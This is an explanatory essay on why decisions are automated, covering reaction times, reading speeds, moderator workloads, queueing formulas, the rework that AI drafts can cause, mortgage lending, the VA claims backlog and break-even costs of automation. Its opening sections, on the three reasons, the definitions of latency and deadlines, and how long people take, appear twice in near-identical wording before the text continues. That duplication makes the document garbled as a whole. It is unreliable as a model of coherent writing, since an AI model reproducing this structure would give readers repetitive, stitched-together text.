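# Why decisions are automated: the volume and cost of decisions versus deadlines too short for people

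## Three reasons to take a decision away from people: deadlines, volume and cost

Automated decision-making is the use of a machine, usually a computer program, to make a decision that a person might otherwise make, such as whether to grant a loan, pay an insurance claim, take down a post or approve a card payment. Banks, insurers, governments and online platforms use it, and it is also built into cars. A common defence is that people are too slow, which can mean two different things. Sometimes no person could decide even one case before the deadline. Far more often, a trained person could easily decide each case in time, but the organisation has too few staff for all the cases, or does not want to pay for more.

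The decision to deploy an airbag has a deadline no person could meet. In a side crash, the occupant is so close to the door that the bag typically has to deploy within the first 10 to 20 milliseconds, according to Mueller's *Airbags*, a guide from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Front airbags have slightly longer, and inflate in less than a twentieth of a second according to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. Sensors measure the impact and an algorithm compares it with a threshold. In newer cars, the threshold is about the force of hitting a rigid wall at 16 miles an hour for someone wearing a seat belt, and at 10 to 12 miles an hour for someone who isn't. In a sense people did make this decision, because engineers chose the thresholds long before the crash.

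Mortgage lenders have enough time for a person to decide each application, but they receive a lot of applications. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a rule of the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, a US lender has 30 days to tell an applicant the result, starting when it has all the information it normally considers. A person can read a complete loan file in much less time than that. Richardson (2026), in *A Stagnant Mortgage Market*, counted 13.5 million US applications in 2025, and the FFIEC (2026), the council of federal bank regulators that publishes the data, counted 4,782 reporting institutions. The average lender therefore received about 2,800 applications a year, or eleven every working day, and some very large lenders received many more.

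### Latency, handling time and two kinds of deadline

Latency is the time from a case's arrival to the decision on it, including any waiting. Handling time is the time a reviewer spends working on the case. If a claim sits in a tray for nine days and then takes twenty minutes to read, nearly all of its latency is waiting. A faster reader would barely shorten the claimant's wait, so a long latency is poor evidence that people think slowly. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, describes the same gap at online platforms. Flagged posts typically wait before a moderator sees them, because staff are limited and the number of flagged posts is large and varies. Platforms commonly use algorithms to sort the queue, so that moderators first see the posts most likely to do harm or reach many viewers.

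Volume is the number of cases that arrive in a given period, and capacity is the number that the available reviewers can finish in that period. Utilisation is volume divided by capacity. The backlog, meaning the cases awaiting a decision, grows without limit when utilisation is 100% or more, but delays become serious well before that.

Machines and people often share the work. In straight-through processing, a case runs from start to finish without human action. In a referral, a case that the machine does not settle goes to a human reviewer. The official commentary on the US lending rule gives an example in which an application's score neither passes nor fails but falls in a "gray band", and the lender's staff then judge the application themselves.

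Deadlines also come in two kinds. A physical deadline is one that the process itself fixes, and no firm or law can lengthen it. A set deadline is one that a firm, an industry or a law chose and could change. Physical deadlines are often no shorter than set ones. Fish spoils on a physical deadline, but the buyer still has all morning to inspect a crate of it. A lender that advertises a decision in sixty seconds has a set deadline that its managers could relax tomorrow, but until they do, it leaves too little time for a person to read most applications.

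### How long people take

Pressing a button when something appears is about the fastest thing a person can do on purpose. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested 1,469 New Zealand adults aged 18 to 65, who clicked a mouse whenever a bull's eye flashed on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after subtracting the delays in the monitor and mouse. Other large studies the paper lists found averages from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, though Woods and colleagues suspect that slow equipment inflated many of those.

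Just detecting the flash took an estimated 131 milliseconds, and a side airbag has to deploy more than a tenth of a second sooner than that. The participants had also done twenty practice trials, were watching the screen, and had nothing to decide. Choosing takes longer. In *How Do Children Deal With Conflict?*, adults who had to select a response and sometimes hold back averaged 433 milliseconds.

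Outside the laboratory, the person who has to decide is usually busy with something else. In a partly automated car, for example, the driver may be watching a video when the car signals them to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, define takeover time as the interval from that signal to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. In one set of 520 cases they review, the average was 2.72 seconds, and averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton's measurements, cited in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent.

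The distribution of these figures has a long tail of slow drivers, so a deadline that suits the average driver is too short for many others. People also tend to take longer when they are given more time, so times measured under a relaxed deadline overstate the minimum they need.

Most office decisions begin with reading. Brysbaert (2024) pooled 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. A later experiment, *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, found a similar rate of 252. At Brysbaert's average, a 500-word statement takes just over two minutes to read, not counting the time needed to decide what to do with it.

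Many content moderators get much less time than that. Moderators in India assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, the University of Queensland (2025) reported from research led by Tania Chatterjee. That leaves 19 seconds for each item, enough to read about 75 words. In *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, an article from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a moderator in Colombia described handling 700 to 1,000 cases a shift at 7 to 12 seconds each. (Those numbers don't quite fit together, since even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take less than three and a half hours.) These figures show the pace that employers demand, not how long a good judgement takes. The Indian moderators coped by favouring whatever was quickest to assess, which could leave harmful posts online and take harmless ones down.

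Investigating a file is orders of magnitude slower, and estimates of the time it takes differ widely. US banks must send the Treasury's financial-crimes unit, FinCEN, a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks criminal. Just documenting why a case does not merit a report takes 25 minutes on average, according to a FinCEN estimate quoted by the law firm Sidley (2020). FinCEN later put the time to complete a report at 1.98 hours, but never explained how it reached that figure, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 15 of them and reported 21.41 hours. The banks benefit from a high estimate, and the two figures may not count the same work, so I would not put much weight on either alone.

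## Three reasons to take a decision away from people: deadlines, volume and cost

Automated decision-making is the use of a machine, usually a computer program, to settle a case that a person might otherwise settle, such as whether to make a loan, pay an insurance claim, take down a post or let a card payment through. Banks, insurers, governments and online platforms all use it, and it is also built into cars. A common defence of the practice is that people are too slow. This can mean that no person could decide even one case before the deadline. It can also mean that a trained person could easily decide a case in time, but more cases arrive than the organisation has staff for, or than it is willing to pay people to decide.

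Airbags are a clear example of a decision with a deadline too short for people. In a side crash, the occupant is so close to the door that the bag typically has to deploy within the first 10 to 20 milliseconds, according to Mueller in *Airbags*, a guide from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Front airbags have slightly longer, and inflate in less than a twentieth of a second, according to the US road-safety agency NHTSA. Sensors measure the impact and an algorithm compares it with a threshold. In newer cars, the threshold is about the force of hitting a rigid wall at 16 miles an hour for someone wearing a seat belt, and at 10 to 12 for someone who isn't. Engineers chose these thresholds long before the crash, so in a sense people still made the decision.

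The deadline for a mortgage decision, by contrast, is long enough for a person to meet. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a rule of the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, a US lender has 30 days to tell the applicant the result, starting once it has all the information it normally considers. But lenders receive a large number of applications. *A Stagnant Mortgage Market* (Richardson, 2026) counted 13.5 million in the US in 2025, and the FFIEC (2026), the council of financial regulators that publishes the data, put the number of reporting institutions at 4,782. That is about 2,800 applications a year for the average lender, or eleven every working day, and some very large lenders receive far more.

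### Latency, handling time and two kinds of deadline

Latency is the time from a case's arrival to the decision on it, including any wait. Handling time is only the time a reviewer spends working on the case. A long latency is poor evidence that people think slowly, because most of it may be waiting. If a claim waits nine days and then takes twenty minutes to read, its latency is about nine days and its handling time is twenty minutes, so a faster reader would barely shorten the claimant's wait. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, describes the same gap at online platforms, where flagged posts typically wait for a moderator because staff are limited and the number of flagged posts can be large and variable. Platforms commonly use an algorithm to sort the queue so that moderators first see the posts most likely to do harm or reach many viewers.

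Volume is the number of cases that arrive in a given time, and capacity is the number that the available reviewers can finish in that time. Utilisation is volume divided by capacity. The backlog is the set of cases that have arrived and still await a decision. It grows without limit when utilisation is 100% or more, and delays get bad well before that.

Machines and people often share the work. In straight-through processing, a case runs from start to finish with no human action. In a referral, a case that the machine does not settle goes to a human reviewer. The official commentary on the US lending rule describes a referral in which an application's score neither passes nor fails but lands in a "gray band", and the lender's staff then judge the application.

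Deadlines are either physical or set. A physical deadline is fixed by the process itself, and no firm or law can extend it. A set deadline is one that a firm, an industry or a law chose and could change. Either kind can be short or long. Fish spoils on a physical deadline, but a buyer still has all morning to inspect a crate of it. A lender that advertises a decision in sixty seconds has a set deadline that is too short for most human reading, though its managers could extend it tomorrow.

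### How long people take

Pressing a button when something appears is about the fastest thing a person can do on purpose. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested this on 1,469 New Zealand adults aged 18 to 65, who clicked a mouse whenever a bull's eye flashed on a screen. Their average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting the delays in the monitor and mouse. Other large studies the paper lists found averages from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, but Woods and colleagues suspect slow equipment inflated many of those.

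Just detecting the flash took an estimated 131 milliseconds or so. A side airbag has to deploy more than a tenth of a second sooner than that. The participants had done twenty practice trials, were watching the screen and had nothing to decide. Choosing takes longer. In *How Do Children Deal With Conflict?*, where people had to select a response and sometimes hold back, adults averaged 433 milliseconds.

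Outside the laboratory, people who have to make a decision are often busy with something else. Research on partly automated cars measures the added delay, because the driver may be watching a video when the car signals for help. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) defines takeover time as the interval from the car's request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. In one set of 520 cases it reviews, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, and the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites measurements by Eriksson and Stanton that ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent.

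Some drivers are much slower than average, so a deadline that suits the average driver is too short for many others. People also tend to take longer when they are given more time, so times measured under a relaxed deadline overstate the minimum they need.

Most office decisions begin with reading. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. A separate experiment, *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, found a similar rate of 252. At Brysbaert's average, a 500-word statement takes just over two minutes to read, not counting the time needed to decide what to do with it.

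Many content moderators get much less time than that. Those in India assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to research led by Tania Chatterjee and reported by the University of Queensland (2025). That leaves 19 seconds for each item, enough to read about 75 words. In *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, an article from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a moderator in Colombia described handling 700 to 1,000 cases a shift at 7 to 12 seconds each. Those numbers don't quite fit together, since 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each take less than three and a half hours. The figures from both countries show the pace that employers demand, not how long a good judgement takes. The Indian moderators often coped by favouring whatever was quickest to assess, which could leave harmful posts online and take harmless ones down.

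Investigating a file takes far longer, and estimates of the time vary widely. US banks must send the Treasury's financial-crimes unit, FinCEN, a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks criminal. Documenting why a case does not merit a report takes 25 minutes on average, according to a FinCEN estimate quoted by the law firm Sidley (2020). For completing a report, FinCEN's 2024 estimate was 1.98 hours, though Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* criticizes the agency for giving no details of the calculation. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 15 of them and arrived at 21.41 hours. The banks have an interest in a high number, and the two estimates may not count the same work. Even the lower one is some thirty thousand times as long as a mouse click, so whether people are too slow depends on the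 task.

### Three conditions

Let *h* be the shortest time in which an available person can be reached, read the case and decide, and let *D* be the deadline. Let *λ* be the arrival rate (the volume), *τ* the average handling time, *c* the number of reviewers and *w* their wage. Let *v* be the average loss that a human check prevents, compared with leaving the case to the machine.

| Obstacle | Condition | In words |
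|---|---|---|
| Reaction speed | *h* > *D* | Even a free person would finish after the deadline |
| Volume | *λτ* > *c* | Work arrives faster than the reviewers can clear it |
| Cost | *wτ* > *v* | The reviewer's time costs more than the check is worth |

Adding staff does not help when a deadline is too short for any person to meet. An airbag, for example, must fire before anyone could react.

In the second condition, *λτ* is the number of reviewers whom the arriving work would keep busy for their whole shift. Suppose, for illustration, that a mortgage application takes an underwriter two hours. The 13.5 million US applications of 2025 would then take 27 million hours, or about 15,000 people working 1,800 hours a year. A country can train that many underwriters. The harder problem is that the number of applications changes from year to year. Richardson's count for 2021, when interest rates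 were at historic lows, was 26.2 million, which on the same assumption needs about 29,000 people. A lender with enough underwriters for 2021 would have had nearly half of them idle in 2025, but if it had hired only enough for 2025, it could not have handled the applications of 2021.

An organization can also meet the second condition without paying for more staff or automation by reducing *τ*, the time spent on each item, for example to nineteen seconds. This clears the queue but makes the decisions worse.

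Volume and cost are harder to separate than they appear in the table. If every check is worth more than it costs, an organisation has good reason to keep hiring until *c* exceeds *λτ*. If it stops sooner, either it cannot find and train people quickly enough, or it has concluded that more checking isn't worth the money. The second is quite often the reason an organisation says it has too many cases.

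The cost condition is also the easiest to manipulate, because both sides of it depend on assumptions. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, a suspicious activity report costs about $100 using FinCEN's estimate of the handling time and about $1,070 using the banks'. The value of *v* depends heavily on whose losses are counted. The lender pays the reviewer, but a wrongly refused applicant bears much of the harm, so a check can waste the lender's money and still be well worth having. The exact break-even point depends on each organisation's costs.

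### The staffing test

The staffing test is whether a trained person, free to start at once, could decide the case before its deadline (*h* < *D*). If so, the obstacle is volume or cost, not reaction speed.

Suppose a hypothetical charity makes emergency grants of £200 to students. The form is 480 words long. A reviewer needs 15 seconds to open it, two minutes to read it and 45 seconds to decide, so *h* and *τ* are both three minutes. Forty requests arrive every hour, day and night, so *λτ* is two.

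Suppose first that the charity's website promises an answer in two seconds. Even a quick reader gets through only about ten words in that time, so the case fails the test, and hiring more people wouldn't help. But the charity set that deadline itself, so people are too slow only as long as it keeps its promise.

Now suppose the promise is ten minutes. A reviewer who is free finishes with seven minutes to spare, so the case passes. The charity needs at least three people at their desks at all hours, since two would be at 100% utilisation. Staffing three desks around the clock takes fourteen full-time posts of 37.5 hours a week, before holidays. If the charity automates at this point, it does so to avoid paying fourteen salaries, which may be a perfectly good reason, rather than because people think too slowly.

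With a deadline of five working days, the same student forms can wait overnight and over the weekend. Reviewing them still takes 336 hours a week, but ten posts now cover the work, which saves four salaries compared with a ten-minute deadline. With a two-second deadline, people could not review the forms at all.

When the deadline is close to the time people need to respond, the test gives a proportion instead of a yes or no. If a car gives its driver eight seconds to take over, most drivers will respond in time but the slowest won't, and whether that counts as a pass depends on how many failures are tolerable. Passing the test removes only one argument for automating the decision, and doesn't show that a person ought to make it.

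Two of the other arguments for automating decisions have nothing to do with deadlines or staff numbers. The first is consistency. Two loan officers may reach different answers on the same file, as may one officer on different days, whereas a fixed scoring rule returns the same answer for the same inputs, even when that answer is wrong. The second is better prediction. If a statistical model forecasts who will repay more accurately than the loan officer does, letting the officer overrule it can make decisions worse on average. In that case *v* is negative, and the human check would not be worth having even if it were instant and free.

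## How too few reviewers turn into long delays

Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 cases an hour, day and night, and must decide each one within a day. A trained reviewer takes six minutes per case, so they can easily decide any single case in time. But each hour's cases require 100 hours of work, so the organisation needs 100 reviewers on duty to keep pace. If it has 95, they finish 950 cases an hour and the backlog grows by 50 every hour.

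After 30 days of continuous operation, 36,000 cases are waiting. A case that arrives then joins the back of the queue, and the 95 reviewers need 36,000 ÷ 950 hours, or about 38, to reach it. They still spend only six minutes on it when they do. In general, once a shortage has lasted for a time *t*, a new case waits

*t* × (*λτ*/*c* − 1)

where *λ* is again the arrival rate, *τ* the handling time and *c* the number of reviewers. In this example the wait is one-nineteenth of *t*. After a year it is 19 days, so being five reviewers short has turned a six-minute decision into one that takes almost three weeks.

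Delays continue after the shortage ends because the waiting cases still have to be cleared. With 101 reviewers, the organisation would need another 150 days to clear the 36,000 cases, and with 110 it would need 15. Hiring and training more reviewers also takes time. In a 2003 review of research on telephone call centres, Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum put the time to hire and train an agent at two or three months and sometimes much longer, while many centres lost more than half their staff each year. If the organisation had only 95 reviewers during three months of hiring and training, 108,000 cases would be waiting at the end.

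### Little's law

Little's law connects the backlog to latency:

*L* = *λW*

*L* is the average backlog, including the cases on reviewers' desks, and *W* is the average latency. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof. The total hours that cases spend in the backlog during some period, divided by the length of the period, is the average backlog. The same total divided by the number of cases is the average latency. The average backlog therefore equals the average latency multiplied by the number of cases per hour. The proof doesn't require cases to arrive steadily or be handled in any particular order, so a manager who knows the backlog and the volume can work out the average latency without timing any cases.

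While a backlog is growing, the average latency can understate how long new applicants will wait. With 95 reviewers, the backlog averages about 18,000 cases over the first 30 days, which gives an average latency of 18 hours. That average is correct for time spent in the queue during the month, but a person who applies on the last day will wait 38 hours, more than twice as long.

### Why 100 reviewers are not quite enough

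If cases always arrived 3.6 seconds apart and always took six minutes each, 100 reviewers could handle them without a queue. But real cases arrive unevenly, and reviewers who are idle during a lull can't save that time for the next rush. The queue therefore keeps growing at 100% utilisation, though more slowly than it does with 95 reviewers.

The Erlang C formula, named after a Danish telephone engineer, gives the probability *P* that a new case has to wait:

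*P* = *B* / (*F* + *B*)

*F* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!

*B* = (*a*ᶜ/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*)

Here *a* is *λτ* (100 reviewers' worth of work in the example), and an exclamation mark after a number means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to that number. *F* is the total weight of the situations in which at least one reviewer is free, and *B* is the total weight of those in which everyone is busy, so *P* is the share of the time when a new case would have to wait. The average wait across all cases is *P* × *τ*/(*c* − *a*).

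With 110 reviewers, *P* is 23.7%. The average wait is 0.237 × 6 minutes ÷ 10, which is 8.5 seconds.

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Cases that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 105% | Nearly all | 38 hours for a new case after 30 days, and rising |
| 101 | 99% | 88% | 5.3 minutes |
| 105 | 95% | 52% | 37 seconds |
| 110 | 91% | 24% | 8.5 seconds |
| 120 | 83% | 3% | 0.6 seconds |

Going from 95 reviewers to 110 raises the wage bill by 16% and cuts the wait from 38 hours to a few seconds. An organisation with a long queue may therefore need far fewer extra reviewers than the length of the queue suggests.

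According to Gans and colleagues, the formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, reviewers take them in order, and nobody gives up waiting. It also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which short cases are common and long ones rare. Call centres break most of these assumptions, but their review also plots 3,867 hours of records from a small call centre, where average waits rose as agents got busier, much as the formula predicts.

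### When handling times vary

Erlang C also assumes that all the reviewers share one queue. Suppose instead that each of the 110 has a separate tray and receives an equal share of the cases. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, gives the average wait for a single reviewer:

wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *s*)/2 × *τ*

*ρ* is utilisation. *s* measures how much handling times vary, and equals their variance divided by the square of their average. It is 0 if every case takes equally long and 1 if handling times follow an exponential distribution.

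At 91% utilisation, the first factor is 10. With exponential handling times and a separate tray for each reviewer, the wait is 10 × 1 × 6 minutes, or an hour. If the same people shared a queue, it would be 8.5 seconds. The wait is longer with separate trays because one reviewer can be idle while cases pile up in front of a colleague.

Variation in how long cases take can lengthen the wait even when the average stays the same. If every case took exactly six minutes, the wait at each tray would be 30 minutes. If 95% of cases took three minutes and the other 5% took 63, the average would still be six minutes, but the wait would be almost three hours because each long case holds up everything behind it.

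### AI drafts that come back as rework

The same formula shows how a tool that saves time on the average case can lengthen the queue. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model a team that either decides cases by hand or reviews drafts written by an AI system. Reviewing a draft is usually quick, but some errors get past the reviewer and return later as rework, and a few cases take far longer than they would have by hand.

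Let the subscript H stand for work by hand and A for work with AI drafts, with rework included in the handling time. The wait is shorter with AI only if

(1 + *s*ₐ)/(1 + *s*ₕ) < (*τ*ₕ/*τ*ₐ)² × (1 − *ρ*ₐ)/(1 − *ρ*ₕ)

The left side is how much more variable the handling times become. The right side is how much extra variability the queue can absorb, which depends on the time saved per case and how busy the team already was.

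In the paper's numerical case, a decision by hand takes an hour on average and varies little (*s* = 0.10). Reviewing a draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes review, and fixing one takes about two hours and 20 minutes. With review, the average time per decision falls to 51 minutes, but *s* rises to 1.25. If a case arrives every two hours on average, the left side of the condition is 2.05 and the right side is 1.59, so the condition fails and the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42.

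In this case, waiting and handling together take about 93 minutes with or without the AI drafts, because the quicker handling makes up for the longer queue. When the team is busier, above about 0.76 cases an hour, the drafts shorten the wait, and at 0.9 cases an hour they cut it from roughly five hours to three. Bartolucci and Vivo chose these figures to illustrate the model rather than measuring them in an office, so they show that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

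AI drafts reduce an overloaded team's total work only if the time to review a draft, plus the average rework per draft, is less than the time to decide the case by hand. If AI drafts cut the average handling time in the 1,000-case example by 15%, rework included, then by the paper's stability condition the 95 reviewers could keep pace if just over a third of the cases went through the AI. But if review takes two minutes and one draft in ten causes 45 minutes of rework, the average is 6.5 minutes per case, and using AI for every case would raise the number of reviewers needed from 100 to more than 108. A manager who timed only the review would record two minutes and think the problem was solved, especially if a different department did the rework.

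Overload also changes how carefully people check. In the model, a reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if that probability exceeds

*θ*/(*κK*)

*θ* is the loss from delaying other cases by spending more time on this one, *κ* is how quickly checking finds errors, and *K* is the loss from an error that escapes. A longer queue raises *θ*, so more drafts go through unchecked. In one calculation, Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common, which created more work and raised the threshold for checking from 10.6% to 32.9%. A reviewer following the rule would then pass a draft with a 30% chance of error without checking it. Given those values, this policy minimises the expected loss, so a reviewer can follow it without being lazy or trusting the machine too much. But an organisation that ignores the harm to applicants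 will set *K* too low and check even less.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, similarly find that the best policy in their model refers fewer cases to people as the backlog grows. The model's AI system gives each case a risk score and refers the riskier ones, but its reliability drifts, so the same score sometimes means a greater expected loss. When the system becomes less reliable, the best policy refers more cases, provided that the added risk outweighs the added congestion.

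They also prove that adjusting the threshold has limits. Suppose, in the 1,000-case example, that a safety rule requires people to see 12% of cases normally and 30% during the fifth of the time when the AI is unreliable. That averages 156 cases an hour, or work for 15.6 reviewers. With 15 reviewers, any policy must either break the safety rule or let the queue grow without limit, unless the organisation hires people or limits arrivals.

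The paper's simulation is less convincing than its proofs. It lists the combined capacity of five reviewers as 7.5 tasks a minute, but each finishes 1.2 a minute, so it should be 6. The best policy's cost was 55% lower than that of a fixed threshold, but the fixed threshold left an average of only 0.22 tasks with the reviewers. Little's law implies that it referred fewer than 3% of tasks, so it was easy to beat. Nearly all of the saving came from responding to the backlog, and responding to drift as well added little.

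### Mortgage lenders and veterans' claims

In *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending*, Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2018) used data on nearly all US mortgages from 2010 to 2016 to compare traditional lenders with those whose application process ran entirely online. After controlling for differences between borrowers, loans and places, they found that online lenders took about 10 days less from application to closing, or 20% of the average. When the number of applications nationwide doubled, as can happen in a refinancing boom, processing took 13.5 days longer at traditional lenders and 7.5 days longer at online ones.

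The online lenders don't seem to have gained this speed by being careless. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, the riskiest part of the market, their default rate was about 25% lower than other lenders'. Relative to other lenders, they also turned down fewer applicants when applications surged, so they weren't keeping up simply by refusing people.

The study can't show how much of the difference was due to automation. The online lenders still employed human underwriters, but in central offices instead of branches. Lenders told the researchers that this made it easier to train new staff and move people to where the work was. Central offices also let underwriters share a queue, which shortens waits even without new software. One of these lenders could approve an online application in as little as eight minutes, but closing a loan took weeks.

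The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) cut a very large backlog of disability claims while people kept deciding them. The VA counts a claim as backlogged only after 125 days, according to PBS's *Veterans Affairs reduces disability claims backlog by one third since March* (2013), so its backlog figures leave out newer claims. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* says the backlog rose sharply after 2011, partly because a court ordered the VA to reconsider 150,000 old cases involving Agent Orange, a defoliant used in the Vietnam War. The VA had also added to the list of illnesses it presumed the chemical had caused. The number of claims had surged, but nothing about an individual claim made it impossible for a person to decide in time.

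The backlog peaked at about 611,000 claims in March 2013. The VA made overtime compulsory for claims processors in its 56 regional offices, as it announced in VA's *Latest Initiative aimed at reducing the backlog*. It also promoted a simpler procedure in which veterans sent in all their evidence at the start and certified that they had no more, as described in a fact sheet from its benefits office, VBA (2013). A year after the peak, the backlog was down to 344,000 and decisions were coming 119 days sooner. The department was also replacing paper files with an electronic system during this time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to overtime and the new procedure.

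Some of the work may have moved to appeals. By early 2015 the backlog had fallen to about 213,500, but pending appeals had risen for 23 weeks in a row to nearly 293,500, according to Sinoway (2015), writing for a veterans' organisation. More decisions lead to more appeals even if their quality stays the same, and AFNS's *Disability claims backlog reduced by 44 percent*, an Air Force news report, said accuracy had improved. The rise in appeals therefore doesn't prove that the VA was making more mistakes, but the backlog figure would not have shown an increase in mistakes because it counted only overdue first decisions.

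Shane (2025), in *Vets disability claims backlog down to 200K cases, a post-pandemic low*, reported that the backlog later returned, passing 400,000 claims after pandemic office closures and an expansion of benefits for toxic exposure. By July 2026 it was below 70,000, according to Kime (2026) in *VA claims backlog drops below 70,000 for first time in six years*. A month later, Katz (2026), in *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, linked the hurry to wrong decisions and prolonged appeals that had left veterans without benefits.

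### Does a short deadline make volume and speed inseparable?

Short waits require spare reviewers, whom the organisation must pay even when they are idle. The deadline determines how many it needs, so at high volume it might seem pointless to ask whether the obstacle is too little time or too many cases.

A tighter deadline makes human review more expensive. In the 1,000-case example, 101 reviewers are enough to start 99% of cases within an hour, but starting 99% within ten seconds takes 123. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, the shorter deadline raises the cost of a decision from $5.05 to $6.15. An organisation could reasonably decide that the extra $1.10 isn't worth paying.

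But high volume makes the reserve cheaper per case. A common guide is the square-root rule, which van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, explain:

*c* = *a* + *β*√*a*

Here *a* is again *λτ*, and *β* sets the size of the reserve. Random rushes and lulls partly cancel out when there are many cases, so the reserve only has to grow with the square root of the work. The following figures assume six-minute cases and *β* = 1.

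| Cases per hour | Reviewers | Share of time idle | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 1,000 | 110 | 9% | 8.5 seconds |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | 1% | Under 1 second |

The objection is therefore strongest where volume is low. If one urgent case arrives each hour and takes six minutes to decide, a reviewer who must always be ready spends 90% of the time waiting, and each decision costs $50 instead of $5. Even then, the reviewer can do less urgent work between cases, as long as that work is easy to interrupt.

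The square-root rule covers random variation around a known average. If the average itself can jump by 20%, the reserve has to be about 20% too, whatever the organisation's size. How much a shortage of reviewers matters depends on the deadline. Suppose arrivals rise to 1,200 an hour for three hours while 110 reviewers are working. By the end, about 300 cases are waiting, and a new one waits 16 minutes. That is far too long if the organisation has promised to start within ten seconds, but it makes no difference if the deadline is the next day.

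No reserve, however large, gets a six-minute decision done within a five-minute deadline.

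## What each decision costs, and why easy cases are automated first

An organisation may automate decisions because a machine is cheaper, even if it has plenty of time to decide each case and can hire as many reviewers as it likes.

If people decide, each case costs *wτ*, the wage multiplied by the handling time. A machine has a fixed cost of *f* a year, which covers building and maintaining it, and a running cost of *m* per case. It may also make mistakes that a reviewer would have avoided. These cost *v* per case on average, the same *v* as in the cost condition earlier. With *λ* cases a year, the machine is cheaper if

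*f* + (*m* + *v*)*λ* < *wτλ*

which means that the volume must exceed

*f* / (*wτ* − *m* − *v*)

The denominator is the saving on each case. If that saving is zero or negative, the machine does not pay for itself at any volume.

If staff time costs $50 an hour, a six-minute case costs $5. Suppose a machine costs $200,000 a year, plus 5 cents a case to run and 95 cents a case in extra mistakes. Before the fixed annual cost, it saves $4 a case, so it breaks even at 50,000 cases a year. An organisation with 1,000 cases an hour receives that many in just over two days. An office with 10,000 cases a year would lose $160,000 annually by automating.

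Running cost often matters much less than the cost of mistakes. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, price a language model's errors and users' waiting time separately. On hard mathematics questions, slower and more expensive "reasoning" models were worth using once a mistake cost more than one cent, if waiting was free. When waiting cost $10 a minute, a mistake had to cost $10 before the slower models were worth using.

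### Small decisions made often

The table compares two hypothetical kinds of decision. The machine has the same fixed and running costs for both, and makes one extra mistake in every 100 cases.

| | Refund requests | Business loans |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 500,000 | 60 |
| Handling time | 6 minutes | 40 hours |
| Human cost per case | $5 | $2,000 |
| Loss from one mistake | $20 | $500,000 |
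| Extra mistakes, per case | $0.20 | $5,000 |
| People, total a year | $2.5 million | $120,000 |
| Machine, total a year | $325,000 | $500,000 |

Automating the refunds saves more than $2 million a year. Automating the loans loses money, and would even if the machine were as accurate as the loan officers, because its fixed cost alone exceeds their pay. Higher loan volume wouldn't help, since each automated loan costs $5,000 in extra mistakes and saves only $2,000 of work. People spend longer on decisions with more at stake, but a loan here takes only 400 times as long to handle as a refund, while a mistake on one loses 25,000 times as much. These figures would be the same if both decisions had a deadline of a month.

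*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) estimates that bakers spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of food. In a small bakery with five bakers earning $48,000 each, a camera system that took over this job would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and run.

Automation is more likely to be worthwhile if many bakeries share one system. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, modelled US jobs that involve visual tasks a computer could do. If each firm had to build its own system, automation would be worthwhile for only 10.8% of those tasks, measured by pay. The share would rise to 96.7% if firms in the same industry group shared systems, and to 99.6% if the whole economy did. An earlier estimate, in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, was that 23% of such work was worth automating, so the exact share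 depends heavily on the assumptions. But the increase from 10.8% to 96.7% comes from spreading the fixed cost over more cases.

Li and colleagues also argue that partial automation will often remain the cheapest choice, because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. Their figures support this best where volume is low, as when firms build their own systems and full automation accounts for only 2.4 of the 10.8 percentage points. When the whole economy shares systems, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6.

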